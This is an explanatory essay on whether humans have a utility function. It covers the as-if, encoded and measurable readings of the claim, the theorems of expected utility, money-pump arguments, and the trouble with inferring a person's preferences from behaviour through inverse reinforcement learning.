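# Do Humans Have a Utility Function?

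## What a utility function is and three ways a person might have one

A utility function is a rule that gives each option or outcome a number, with higher numbers for those a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to model shoppers and investors, philosophers use them to define rational choice, and neuroscientists have looked for something like them in the brain since the late 1990s. People have long disagreed about whether humans have one, partly because "have" can mean three things. The first is that a person's choices look like those of someone maximising a utility function. The second is that the person's brain holds the values and uses them to choose. The third is that outcomes matter to the person by a definite amount, which different methods could measure. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the other two.

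### From a ranking to a number

Suppose Maya likes chocolate cake best, lemon tart second, and fruit salad least. A preference is a comparison between options like these. Maya prefers the tart to the fruit salad if she considers the tart more desirable, or more worth choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preference in roughly this way, though many economists use the word to mean only that she would pick the tart.

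If Maya can compare any two of the desserts, and her comparisons do not run in a circle, numbers can represent her ranking. This kind of utility is called ordinal because only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 900 work as well as 1, 2 and 3.

Ordinal numbers are not much use once outcomes depend on chance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while a toss between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second toss's average to 5. The second toss now looks better, although nobody's preferences have changed.

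The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to learn more than a ranking from a person's preferences. Suppose Maya can have either the tart for certain or a lottery that gives her cake or fruit salad, and we adjust the chance of cake until she is indifferent between the tart and the lottery. If this happens when the chance of cake is three quarters, a scale with fruit salad at 0 and cake at 1 puts the tart at 0.75. A scale with fruit salad at 1 and cake at 5 puts the tart at 4. The two scales have different zeros and different units, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, but on both of them the step from fruit salad to tart is three times the step from tart to cake. Utility whose differences can be compared in this way is called cardinal.

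The procedure assumes that Maya values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Here that is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75. Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* gives another example. A lottery ticket offers a 1 in 10,000 chance of a holiday in Greece, with utility 60,000, and otherwise loses the buyer five euros, with utility −7. Its expected utility is about −1, so someone who assigns utility 0 to keeping the five euros should not buy it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over gambles obey certain axioms has a utility function whose expected value represents those preferences.

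Even cardinal numbers don't measure how much Maya likes cake in any absolute sense, and we can't use them to compare her liking with anyone else's. A friend might have exactly the same numbers and find all three desserts slightly disgusting.

### What "having" one commits us to

On the as-if reading, Maya has a utility function if an observer can describe her choices as maximising one, whatever goes on inside her. The claim is false if no function of the agreed kind reproduces her choices. Suppose she pays a little to swap fruit salad for tart, pays again to swap tart for cake, and then pays to swap cake for fruit salad. No assignment of numbers to the three desserts fits these choices. An observer who may also assign numbers to the act of swapping can fit them, so whether the claim is false depends on which kind of function was agreed. Moscati takes the as-if view of both expected utility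 theory and prospect theory, the rival account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Advocates of prospect theory usually present it as the more psychologically realistic of the two.

The encoded reading also requires that something in Maya's mind or brain represent the values of the desserts and cause her choice. This claim could be false because there is no such representation. Perhaps she sees the menu and orders what she ordered last time. It could also be false because the signal that rises and falls with the value of each dessert has no effect on what she orders. In that case, even an accurate recording of the signal would be misleading. Showing that the signal affects her choice requires some kind of intervention.

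On the measurable-quantity reading, each outcome has a magnitude for Maya, such as how much it satisfies her or how strongly she desires it, and independent ways of measuring it agree. One could ask her to rate the desserts, see what she will pay for each, or find out which gambles she accepts. Some disagreement between these methods is only noise. But if careful methods keep ranking the desserts differently, or spacing them very differently, they aren't all measuring the same quantity, even if each measures something.

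The claim that something has a utility function can be true in one of these senses and false in the others. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, an observer can write down a utility function that peaks at 20 and predicts every click of the switch, so the thermostat has a utility function in the as-if sense. An old-fashioned thermostat works by a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks a circuit. Nothing in it represents the value of a warm or cold room, and nothing in it enjoys either, so it has no utility function in the other two senses.

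In the reverse case, a person has stored values but makes inconsistent choices. Kaj Sotala's post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example in its summary of decision field theory, a model that the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. Action A has a payoff of 200 in one circumstance and −200 in another, while action B has payoffs of −500 and 500. These payoffs stay fixed, but the person's attention drifts between the two circumstances as they deliberate, adding weight to one action and then the other until one crosses a threshold. The person picks A if their attention lingers on the first circumstance and B if it lingers on the second, so they can pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday. The stored values drive the choice, but no single fixed ranking of A and B reproduces the result. At best, a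 statistical description could predict how often the person picks each action.

A person can also choose something other than what they enjoy most. Suppose a man always orders cake out of habit, though he likes sorbet more by his own ratings and every other recordable sign of pleasure. His enjoyment may be measurable, but he isn't maximising it when he orders.

People who argue about this online often mean different things by "having a utility function" without noticing. Sotala grants that some enormously complicated function could model a person's preferences, but objects that utility theory gives no serious account of deliberation. One reader defends the theory by pointing out that economics predicts quite well that demand falls when prices rise. That supports the claim that people behave as if they had a utility function, but Sotala's complaint is about mental process. Sotala can therefore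 accept the defence, and more or less does, without giving up the complaint.

A later LessWrong post, *Against utility functions*, set off a similar exchange. The poster calls utility functions at best an occasionally useful metaphor in discussions of human ethics. A commenter replies that they are more than a metaphor, because any consistent preference ordering that respects probability must have the structure of a utility function. The poster answers that people cannot know probabilities to arbitrary precision or compute utilities in time to act. The commenter points out that only an agent that consults an explicit table of its own utilities would need to do so, and that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not assume such an agent. The commenter is right about the theorem, but it begins from preferences that are already consistent. Another participant replies that humans still don't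 have a utility function. Whether they do, even in the as-if sense, depends on how they actually choose.

### From pleasure to gambles to neurons

"Utility" originally meant usefulness. Broome (1991), in *Utility*, quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for whom utility was a property of objects, their tendency "to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". Nineteenth-century economists came to treat it as an amount of feeling. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Francis Ysidro Edgeworth (1881) imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that would measure a person's pleasure from moment to moment. He wanted the measure for ethics as much as for economics. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, argues that Edgeworth's ethics ranked races, sexes and classes and made existing hierarchies look scientific. Later economists, beginning with Joseph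 Schumpeter, dropped the utilitarianism and kept the mathematical tools.

Economists also stopped treating utility as a feeling, but they kept the utility function. An essay in Liberty Matters (2018) notes that the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto gave up his measure of pure economic satisfaction between one major book and the next. He replaced it with indifference curves, which join combinations of goods a person likes equally and require only that the person can rank the combinations. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, traces the change partly to a shift in what counted as evidence, since by the early twentieth century examining one's own feelings no longer passed for scientific observation. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and tried to rebuild the theory of the consumer from observable behaviour alone. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*,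 finds it misleading to describe him, as the usual account does, as a behaviourist out to abolish utility, because from about the middle of that same year he was arguing for ordinal utility.

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern made utility cardinal again, using gambles instead of the direct measurement of pleasure that Edgeworth had wanted. Daniel Bernoulli had averaged utilities as early as 1738, but by the early 1940s few economists still supported the idea. Samuelson, too, was at first a severe critic of the new version. It nevertheless dominated the economics of risky choice from the early 1950s to the 1990s, according to Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*. Laboratory research then revived the psychological view of utility. In 1999 the neuroscientists Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher reported that signals in a monkey's parietal cortex tracked the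 size and probability of the juice it could win. Most researchers in neuroeconomics, the field that grew from such work, now hold that the brain computes some form of utility, writes Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*. Some recordings even resemble the cardinal measure Edgeworth wanted. Philosophers have been warier. Roberto Fumagalli, for example, argues that a neural notion of utility has added another meaning to a word that already had too many.

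### Why utility is not pleasure, welfare or selfishness

The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* define an outcome's utility as the extent to which a person wants it to come about, for whatever reason. This is the sense used in decision theory, where "people maximise utility" doesn't mean "people are out for their own pleasure", though the lasting influence of Bentham's use of the word can make it sound that way. A mother who knowingly accepts hardship for her children is acting on her utilities, and so is a soldier who chooses a painful death to save comrades. Perhaps people like them always secretly expect to be better off, but that would be a discovery about human motives and could not follow from the definition.

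Defining utility as a person's own welfare could also make sound reasoning look like a mistake. Someone who gives up some of her own good to spare others pain would break the rule to maximise expected utility, even though her beliefs may be accurate and her methods effective. Anyone who objects to her conduct on selfish grounds is objecting to her goals. Another example, from the notes, is a person in an abusive relationship whose partner has manipulated her into wanting above all to please him. Her actions may serve her desires well. The problem is with her desires, but a theory that judged her actions by her welfare would attribute it to her reasoning.

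Even if utility covers every motive, from hunger to moral duty, one number should be enough according to the notes, because a person facing a decision has to make a single choice and cannot do one thing on moral grounds and another on emotional grounds. The motives somehow have to be combined into an overall ranking. This is a decent argument for the as-if reading but a weak one for the encoded reading. As the notes acknowledge, a single function can still describe the overall output even if 23 separate factors turn out to excite and inhibit one another in a tangled network.

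Utility is more easily confused with welfare than with pleasure, because economists use "utility" for both a person's wellbeing and the number that represents her preferences. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks this double use has done real damage. If a person can choose between one unit of benefit for certain and an even chance of two units or none, she is by definition indifferent when the units are units of expected utility. But when they are units of wellbeing, such as hours of something that makes her life go well, she may sensibly prefer the certain unit.

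The economist Kenneth Arrow saw in 1951 that more than one set of numbers can fit a person's choices among gambles. Maya's numbers were 0 for fruit salad, 0.75 for tart and 1 for cake, and she maximised their average. If we square them, the tart drops to about 0.56, but her behaviour fits the new scale equally well if we describe her as maximising the average of the square root. So the tart might be three quarters of the way from fruit salad to cake in wellbeing, or only a little over half, with a dislike of risk making up the rest. John Harsanyi, another economist, held that the original numbers do show how much importance a person attaches to each outcome. Broome replies that Harsanyi was relying on the name "utility", although he allows that a better argument was available in Harsanyi's own work. Maya's choices among lotteries fit both accounts of the tart, so deciding between them would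 require a measure of her wellbeing that doesn't depend on gambles.

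## What the mathematical theorems about preference prove

A person who can rank a finite list of options always has an ordinal utility function, which can be built by counting. Suppose Maya prefers chocolate cake to lemon tart and lemon tart to fruit salad. Each option gets one point for itself and one for every other option on the list that she likes no better. Fruit salad gets 1, lemon tart 2 and chocolate cake 3. If we add a cheese plate that she likes as much as the tart, the tart and the cheese plate both get 3 and the cake gets 4.

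The count never fails because Maya's preferences are transitive and complete. Suppose she likes X at least as much as Y. By transitivity, she also likes X at least as much as everything she ranks level with Y or below it, so X's count can't be lower than Y's. If she strictly prefers X, its count is higher, because it includes X and Y's count doesn't. Completeness is needed because if Maya had no view on cake versus cheese, their counts would still imply a ranking that she doesn't have.

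The utility numbers add no information to the ranking. Anyone with a complete and transitive ranking of a finite list of options can be described as if they maximize a utility function, so the only doubt is whether people have such rankings.

### Four axioms and an average

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes. It has four axioms:

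- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q for the person, and Q at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- Continuity: if the person prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q and some other mixture of them is worse.
- Independence: if the person prefers P to Q, they also prefer a given chance of P to the same chance of Q when the remaining probability goes to the same third lottery. The same holds for indifference.

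If and only if a person's preferences obey all four, there is a function u on outcomes such that they find P at least as good as Q exactly when

Σ P(x)u(x) ≥ Σ Q(x)u(x),

which means that P has at least as much expected utility as Q. Any other function that does this job has the form au + b, with a positive, so only the unit and the zero are free.

The exact wording of the axioms matters. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, put the theorem into Lean, a program that checks proofs. Li's continuity axiom is too strong because it also covers the case where P and Q are equally good. In that case, some mixture of P and something worse would have to be better than P itself, which independence rules out. Only someone indifferent between all lotteries could satisfy all of Li's axioms. The strict version above avoids this problem. Lean checks only whether a conclusion follows from the axioms,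 so a human reader has to notice if the axioms differ from the intended ones.

The construction starts as it did with Maya's tart. Suppose Ravi has won a competition. Prize A is a fortnight in Japan, B is a weekend in Wales and C is a cinema voucher, and he prefers them in that order. We set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then look for a gamble between A and C that he likes exactly as much as getting B for certain. Continuity and independence guarantee that there is one. If it gives him a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C, then u(B) = 0.7.

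This is enough to work out how he will choose between other lotteries. In a coin toss between B and C, independence means Ravi won't mind if we replace B with the 0.7 gamble he likes equally well. The toss then gives him a 0.35 chance of A and otherwise C, so he should prefer a 0.4 chance of A. Every lottery over the three prizes reduces in this way to a single chance of A, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. So the averaging in the theorem is just the arithmetic of compound chances. Outcomes better than A fit on the same scale. If Ravi is indifferent between A for certain and an even chance of some better prize or C, the better prize has utility 2.

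The replacement step assumes that Ravi cares about the final probabilities and not about how many stages the lottery has. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this assumption as a fifth axiom. Li instead builds it into the definition of a lottery, which is only a list of final probabilities.

Ravi also knows the odds, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only cases like his, in which the options are described with their probabilities (Mongin and Pivato 2018). In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem for cases where the probabilities aren't given. It derives both the person's probabilities and their utilities from their preferences alone.

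Ramsey had already described a way to do this in 1926. He first finds a proposition such that the person doesn't care whether it is true, perhaps that the number of stars is even. Suppose they are indifferent between "A if even, C if odd" and "C if even, A if odd". If they maximise expected utility, they must think the proposition exactly as likely as not, so it can serve as a fair coin for measuring everything else. The method fails if the person has no such proposition. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* objects that rationality can hardly require one, and makes a similar complaint about some of Savage's axioms.

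### The same choices from different numbers

Maya's choices still fitted after we squared her numbers and changed the averaging rule to match, and the theorem doesn't force Ravi's 0.7 on us either. Replace u with v = e^u, so that C, B and A go from 0, 0.7 and 1 to 1, 2.01 and 2.72. If we averaged the new numbers we would get his choices wrong, because the 0.7 gamble would score 0.7 × 2.72 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.20, which is more than B's 2.01, and Ravi is indifferent between them. Suppose instead that we rank gambles by a probability-weighted geometric mean, raising each outcome's value to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The gamble now scores 2.72^0.7 × 1^0.3 = 2.01, the same as B. It works for every lottery, because

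∏ v(x)^P(x) = e^(Σ P(x)u(x)),

and e raised to a larger power is a larger number. No choice that Ravi could ever make would favour one description over the other. Yet on the first scale the step from C to B is 2.3 times the step from B to A, and on the second it is only 1.4 times as large.

This doesn't contradict the uniqueness result, which depends on a condition. Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the function is unique, up to the choice of zero and unit, given that we require its expected value to represent the ranking. We choose to require this, usually because averages are convenient, and nothing in Ravi's choices forces us to.

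The philosopher Lyle Zynda made the same kind of argument in 2000 about degrees of belief. If we multiply someone's probabilities by 9 and add 1, an impossibility gets 1, a certainty gets 10, and each side of a fair coin gets 5.5. These numbers can't be probabilities, even on a stretched scale, because the two sides of the coin add up to 11, while the certainty that one of them will land up gets 10. But if we multiply each outcome's utility by its new number, subtract that utility once, and add up the results, every option scores nine times its old expected utility, so the ranking of options stays the same.

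Zynda suggested that someone who takes degrees of belief to be real should count as real only what all such representations share. He thought they share only a ranking of things by how likely the person considers them. A similar policy for utility would discard Ravi's 0.7 and keep only the order of his prizes.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that this discards too much. If you could win a prize by betting either that 2 + 2 is 4 or that George W. Bush is an alien, you would hardly need to think about which to choose. You might hesitate between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. The natural explanation is that you see a much larger difference in likelihood between the first two claims than between the second two, and a ranking alone can't represent the size of that difference.

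### From choices to attitudes

Like Zynda, Meacham and Weisberg doubt that the theorems are a guide to the mind. They point out that we can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but it is still a cash machine. In their other example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now believes that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him his old utilities, because preferences are its only input. Perhaps no mind could have preferences that conflict with its beliefs and desires in this way, but that would be a further assumption about psychology, which the theorem doesn't contain.

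Anyone who wants to infer people's real desires from the theorem has to add a premise connecting the two, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that no such premise will do. The factual claim that people's preferences obey the axioms and that the resulting numbers describe their desires conflicts with the experimental record. A weaker claim is that this is approximately true, but they think rival theories fit the data better, though they acknowledge some dissent. An even weaker claim is that the numbers would describe our desires if our preferences did obey the axioms. There is no evidence for or against this, because nobody has studied such people.

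Alternatively, the premise could define "utility" as whatever number the theorem assigns. People who violate the axioms would then have no utilities, and "you ought to maximise expected utility" would be empty advice, since everyone who has utilities in this sense already does.

The gap also weakens the theorem as an argument about rationality. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the usual argument, which assumes that the function in the theorem is the person's true utility function. Meacham and Weisberg imagine a man, Jones, who wants above all to drink the whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. If his behaviour fits a utility function that a puritan could have, he has broken none of the axioms.

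This is a strong case against using the theorems to support the encoded reading. It doesn't affect the as-if reading, which claims only that a representation exists. Meacham and Weisberg think the theorem is irrelevant to that reading, because saying that someone chooses as if maximising expected utility means only that they obey the axioms. That seems a little harsh, since an economist who learns Ravi's 0.7 from one gamble can predict his choices in many others, and it would be far from obvious that this was possible without the theorem.

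### Whether different numbers describe different minds

Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, accepts that the same choices fit many sets of numbers, but draws a different lesson from it. Lengths also fit more than one set of numbers. A two-metre rod and a three-metre rod laid end to end measure five metres. We could instead measure each rod by 10 raised to the power of its length in metres, which gives 100 and 1,000 for the rods and 100,000 for the pair. On this scale we multiply instead of adding, and "twice as long" becomes "the square of". Nobody would conclude that lengths can only be ranked, or that the two scales describe different rods.

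Elliott's exponential example applies this to beliefs, and Ravi's utilities work the same way. We take averages with u and geometric means with v, but both represent the same structure. On the v scale, going from C to B multiplies the value by 2.01, and going from B to A multiplies it by 1.35. The logarithms of those factors are 0.7 and 0.3, so the original comparison is preserved. It seemed to change only because we subtracted values on the v scale instead of taking their ratios. By the same reasoning, Zynda's policy of keeping only what all the scales share would make addition meaningless for length in metres.

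Elliott also can't treat all descriptions that fit the same choices as equivalent, because then a realist would have nothing left to be right about. Elliott's test for equivalence is whether we can translate beliefs and utilities separately, value by value, so that every combination of the two yields the same preferences after translation as before. The exponential versions and Zynda's both pass.

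One theory that fails lets the value of an outcome depend on which state of the world comes about. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2023) gives an example. A woman's husband is paralysed by a neurological illness and may recover within the year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must put his chance of recovery at 90%. But she would probably value money more if he were well and they could spend it together. If it would be worth three times as much then, her indifference means she puts his chance of recovery at 75%.

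One of these states of mind is much more hopeful than the other, but her choices among such policies can't show which one she is in. Savage knew of the difficulty and wrote to the mathematician Robert Aumann that he would live with it "until something better comes along". Tsakas proposes adding a second event that the wife doesn't care about once her husband's health is settled, such as whether he received a drug or a placebo in a trial. Her bets on that event can reveal her beliefs about his recovery. The method still needs an assumption about what she cares about, but this assumption is easier to defend.

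Elliott's argument removes an objection to the encoded reading, because the existence of v doesn't show that the spacing of Ravi's utilities is unreal. But the argument doesn't supply evidence for that reading. As a realist, Elliott also holds that beliefs and utilities exist independently of preferences and help to cause them, and no theorem about preferences could establish that.

The measurable-quantity reading faces a further problem, which is that this spacing may not match the spacing of anything else. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, like Broome, doubted Harsanyi's step from these utilities to wellbeing because the two might be spaced differently. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "wellbeing" probably had no single settled spacing before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to propose one. Greaves may well be right about the word, but this doesn't make Ravi's gambles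 agree with his reports of satisfaction, and the measurable-quantity reading depends on that kind of agreement.

### What is lost when an axiom fails

Without transitivity there may be no utility function, as when Maya paid to swap her desserts in a circle. Experimenters have observed many violations of independence, but a person who violates only independence may still rank lotteries in a way that some function can represent. That function won't be an average of the outcomes' utilities.

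Continuity fails for people with lexicographic preferences, who compare options the way a dictionary orders words, looking at the second feature only to break ties on the first. Imagine someone who puts survival before money in this way. Let A be two euros, B one euro and C death. This person prefers A to B and B to C, but would take B over any gamble between A and C, even one with a one-in-a-trillion chance of death. If u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 as before, no number can serve as u(B), because it would have to be smaller than 1 and yet larger than 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and every other number below 1.

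We can still describe the person with two numbers per lottery, the chance of survival and the expected money, if we compare the chance of survival first and use the money only to break ties. But there is no longer a rate of exchange between the two. Few people seem to treat the risk of death this way, since most of us will cross a busy road to save a euro on coffee.

If both features vary continuously, even an ordinal utility function is impossible. Suppose someone ranks cars by safety and uses comfort only to break ties. At each level of safety, the function would have to give the most comfortable car a higher number than the least comfortable one. The intervals between these pairs of numbers couldn't overlap, so each would contain a fraction that lies in no other. But a continuous scale has more levels of safety than there are fractions, so no such function can exist. The count at the start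 of this section works because the list is finite.

Completeness is an idealisation, as Li concedes, because people sometimes find options hard to compare. Suppose Elena has to choose between a career in music and one in law, and neither seems better to her, even if law pays an extra thousand euros a year. She isn't indifferent between the two careers, because if she were, the extra money would make her prefer law. She prefers law with the extra money to law without it, but can't rank either against music.

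A set of utility functions can represent Elena's preferences, although no single function can. One function in the set assigns 10 to music, 6 to law and 7 to law with the bonus, and another assigns them 4, 8 and 9. We say Elena prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives it the higher number. Every function ranks law with the bonus above law without it, but some rank music above both and others rank it below both. Such a set describes her preferences accurately, but it doesn't predict which career she will take when she has to choose.

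The axiom also covers many comparisons that nobody faces. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of comparing peace in Syria with a lottery that offers a one in four chance of peace in Syria and otherwise the ability to play the piano. Anyone who actually received this offer would have to revise their picture of the world, so their choice might not show how they ranked the two before. Choices alone therefore can't reveal all the preferences that the theorem assumes.

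### Why money pumps don't describe people

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. If Maya pays ten cents for each swap, from fruit salad to tart to cake and back to fruit salad, she has spent thirty cents to end up with the dessert she started with, and the trader can repeat the process. Li rules out cyclic preferences because they can be exploited in this way.

The argument has some force as advice. Maya doesn't want to pay for nothing, but her preferences lead her to, so she has a reason by her own standards to revise them. It is less convincing as an argument for completeness. A trader might get Elena to swap law with the bonus for music, and then music for law without the bonus, since she doesn't think either swap makes her worse off, and this would leave her a thousand euros a year poorer. But she can protect herself without ranking music against law, by refusing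 any swap that would leave her with something worse than an option she has already given up.

A money pump is very weak evidence about how people actually choose. Many habits persist even though they cost money, such as paying for a gym one never visits. To conclude that people don't have cyclic preferences because such preferences are expensive, we would need traders who find the cycles, losses large enough for people to notice, and people who respond by removing the cycles from their preferences. Maya could walk away after the first round with the rest of her money and her cyclic preferences intact.

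The chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* presents its model of rational preference as normative, and says that economists can use it to describe behaviour only if they add the hypothesis that people are largely rational. Researchers can test part of that hypothesis by checking whether people's purchases satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a condition that purchases must meet for a utility function to explain them.

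## Why almost any behaviour fits some utility function

Purchases can fail GARP only if the researcher has decided beforehand what counts as the same good. Without that decision, every pattern of behaviour fits some utility function, because we can assign 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else they could have done. If Maya pays for three dessert swaps and ends up with the dessert she started with, each swap gets 1 and each refusal gets 0, so she has maximised her utility every time. The same method gives a rock a utility function, with 1 for lying still and 0 for everything else.

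We can also assign numbers to whole histories, meaning complete accounts of everything that happens. The history in which Maya goes round the circle gets 1 and all the others get 0. If she also sneezes at 3.15 that afternoon, we can say she strongly preferred to sneeze at exactly 3.15 on that day.

### Options that never come up twice

The recipe can't fail because transitivity only restricts choices when the same option comes up more than once. If we describe what Maya gets from her first swap as "tart", it is the same option she later gives up for cake. But if we describe it as "tart, just after giving up fruit salad", she may never face that option again. A complete history never comes up twice, so choices between histories can't conflict with each other.

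We can see how much we lose by describing options this finely if we count the possible patterns of choice. Suppose we offer Maya every pair from a list of three desserts. Her three choices can turn out in eight ways, of which six fit a strict ranking and two are circular. With five desserts there are ten pairs and 1,024 possible patterns, of which only 120 fit a ranking. With ten desserts there are 45 pairs, and only about one pattern in ten million fits. If we fix the list in advance and Maya's 45 choices fit a ranking, we therefore learn a good deal about her, but we learn nothing from a fit if we allow histories, because then every pattern fits.

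Fixing the options in advance therefore makes the as-if reading testable, but we might list them wrongly. Perhaps Maya likes variety, and a second tart is not the same to her as a first. If so, a circle in her choices might only show that our list treated the two as one option.

In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Sotala allowed that an "insanely complex" utility function could model a person. A commenter replied that the function need not be complex. We can take any model that predicts what the person will do, then add one step that assigns 1 to the predicted action and 0 to the rest, and another that picks the action with the highest number. The result is a utility maximiser that behaves exactly like the original model and is hardly any longer. Commenters argued about whether this trivial construction should count. When asked what it was useful for, the commenter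 who proposed it answered that it gives us a common framework for comparing agents of any kind.

In another forum exchange, a critic compared such functions to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. The critic argued that if a function can be computed only in hindsight, the agent isn't using it to choose and no observer can use it to predict. The defender replied that the new model does predict, because it does whatever the agent would do in the same environment. That is true, but the original model makes all the predictions, since the function assigns a 1 to an action only after the choice has been made.

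A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can assign only the values 0 and 1 to outcomes. Another objection in these exchanges is that such a function must take every value in between, but that is true only when lotteries are included. If one history has utility 1 and all the others have utility 0, a lottery with a 30% chance of that history has utility 0.3. The function also implies that Maya always prefers the gamble that gives her the best chance of living out exactly the history she does live out. This is bizarre, but her actual behaviour could never refute it, because it is a single history.

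### Prediction and compression

A fairer test is whether the function predicts choices we didn't use to build it. We could show Maya 30 of the 45 pairs, work out as much of her ranking as we can, and use it to predict her choices from the other 15. The trivial recipe fails this test because it can't predict a choice before she makes it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a related test in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns". He held that data contain a real pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing every item. A list of Maya's 45 choices takes 45 bits, one for each pair. There are about 3.6 million ways to rank ten desserts, so naming one ranking takes only about 22 bits. If two of her choices go against the ranking, saying which two takes about ten more bits, and the total is still well below 45. The trivial function needs a separate entry for every choice, so it saves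 nothing.

This is also a reply to the commenter who defended the trivial recipe as compact. The recipe's output is short only because the model of behaviour it starts from is short, and adding the ones and zeros makes that model slightly longer. For the rock, "it stays where it is" is already a complete description.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, looked for a compact function of this kind to describe how people treat strangers. Participants repeatedly chose between two options, each giving one payoff to themselves and another to a stranger. Each payoff was a whole number from 1 to 5, giving 625 possible games. The researchers compared 526 candidate utility functions, penalising complexity, and selected one with seven parameters. According to the fitted values, most people put some positive weight on the stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on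 their own.

Seven numbers are far fewer than one per game, so this is a real pattern in Dennett's sense. But Stanley and colleagues warn that a function can give stable results and still misdescribe people's motives. For example, if it has no term for altruism, the fitted function will represent a person's concern for others as a dislike of inequality. It could then predict many of the person's choices correctly but be wrong about the reasons for them.

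### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Nadia says she is on a diet, but she eats a slice of cake at nine o'clock every night. Her behaviour is easy to predict and describe, but it is much harder to say what she wants.

Inverse reinforcement learning methods start from someone's policy, a rule saying which action to take in each situation, and look for the reward function it maximises. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting from a reward function and searching for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same policy. A function that gives zero to everything fits any policy. If nothing Nadia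 does earns any reward, all policies are equally good, so eating cake every night is optimal.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they also favoured functions that are zero in all but a few situations. These rules of thumb are sensible, but they are assumptions the analyst adds to the observed behaviour.

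Many other reward functions fit as well. Suppose a good night's sleep is worth 10 to Nadia, cake helps her sleep, and she counts a reward that comes one step later at nine tenths of its value. She eats the cake because it leads to something worth 9 to her now. But we could equally say that sleep is worth nothing to her and that eating cake is worth 9 in itself. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule. Take any function h that assigns a number to each situation, and replace the reward r(s, a) for action a in situation s with

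r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where β is the discount, here 0.9, and E[h(s′)] is the average value of h in the situation that comes next. Over time all the additions cancel except the first −h(s), which depends on where Nadia starts and not on what she does. The best policy is therefore the same as before. In the example, h is 10 for sleeping well and 0 for everything else.

The two descriptions predict different behaviour if somebody starts putting coffee in the cake. Nadia will stop eating it if she wants sleep and carry on if she wants cake. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, treat this as the central problem in applying what we learn from a person's past behaviour to new settings. One solution is to watch the person in more than one setting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that two sufficiently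 different environments are enough to recover the reward function up to a constant. Their proof assumes that we already know how the person turns rewards into choices.

Inferred rewards can be very useful for prediction. Rawat and Rust describe a 2008 study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers in which Brian Ziebart and colleagues correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in data held back for testing. Another project inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Its reward function had 360 million parameters, more than three for every trip, so a reward function can predict well without being compact.

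### Separating wants from mistakes

So far we have assumed that Nadia is good at getting what she wants, perhaps with some random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and lapses. A planner and a reward function explain the person if together they produce the person's actual policy.

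Nadia could be a cake-lover who values cake above losing weight, has a competent planner, and only talks about dieting. Or she could be a weak-willed dieter who values losing weight more, but whose planner puts too much emphasis on whatever is in front of her. She might also have no preference, in which case her reward function would be zero everywhere and her planner would have her eat whatever is on the kitchen counter at nine.

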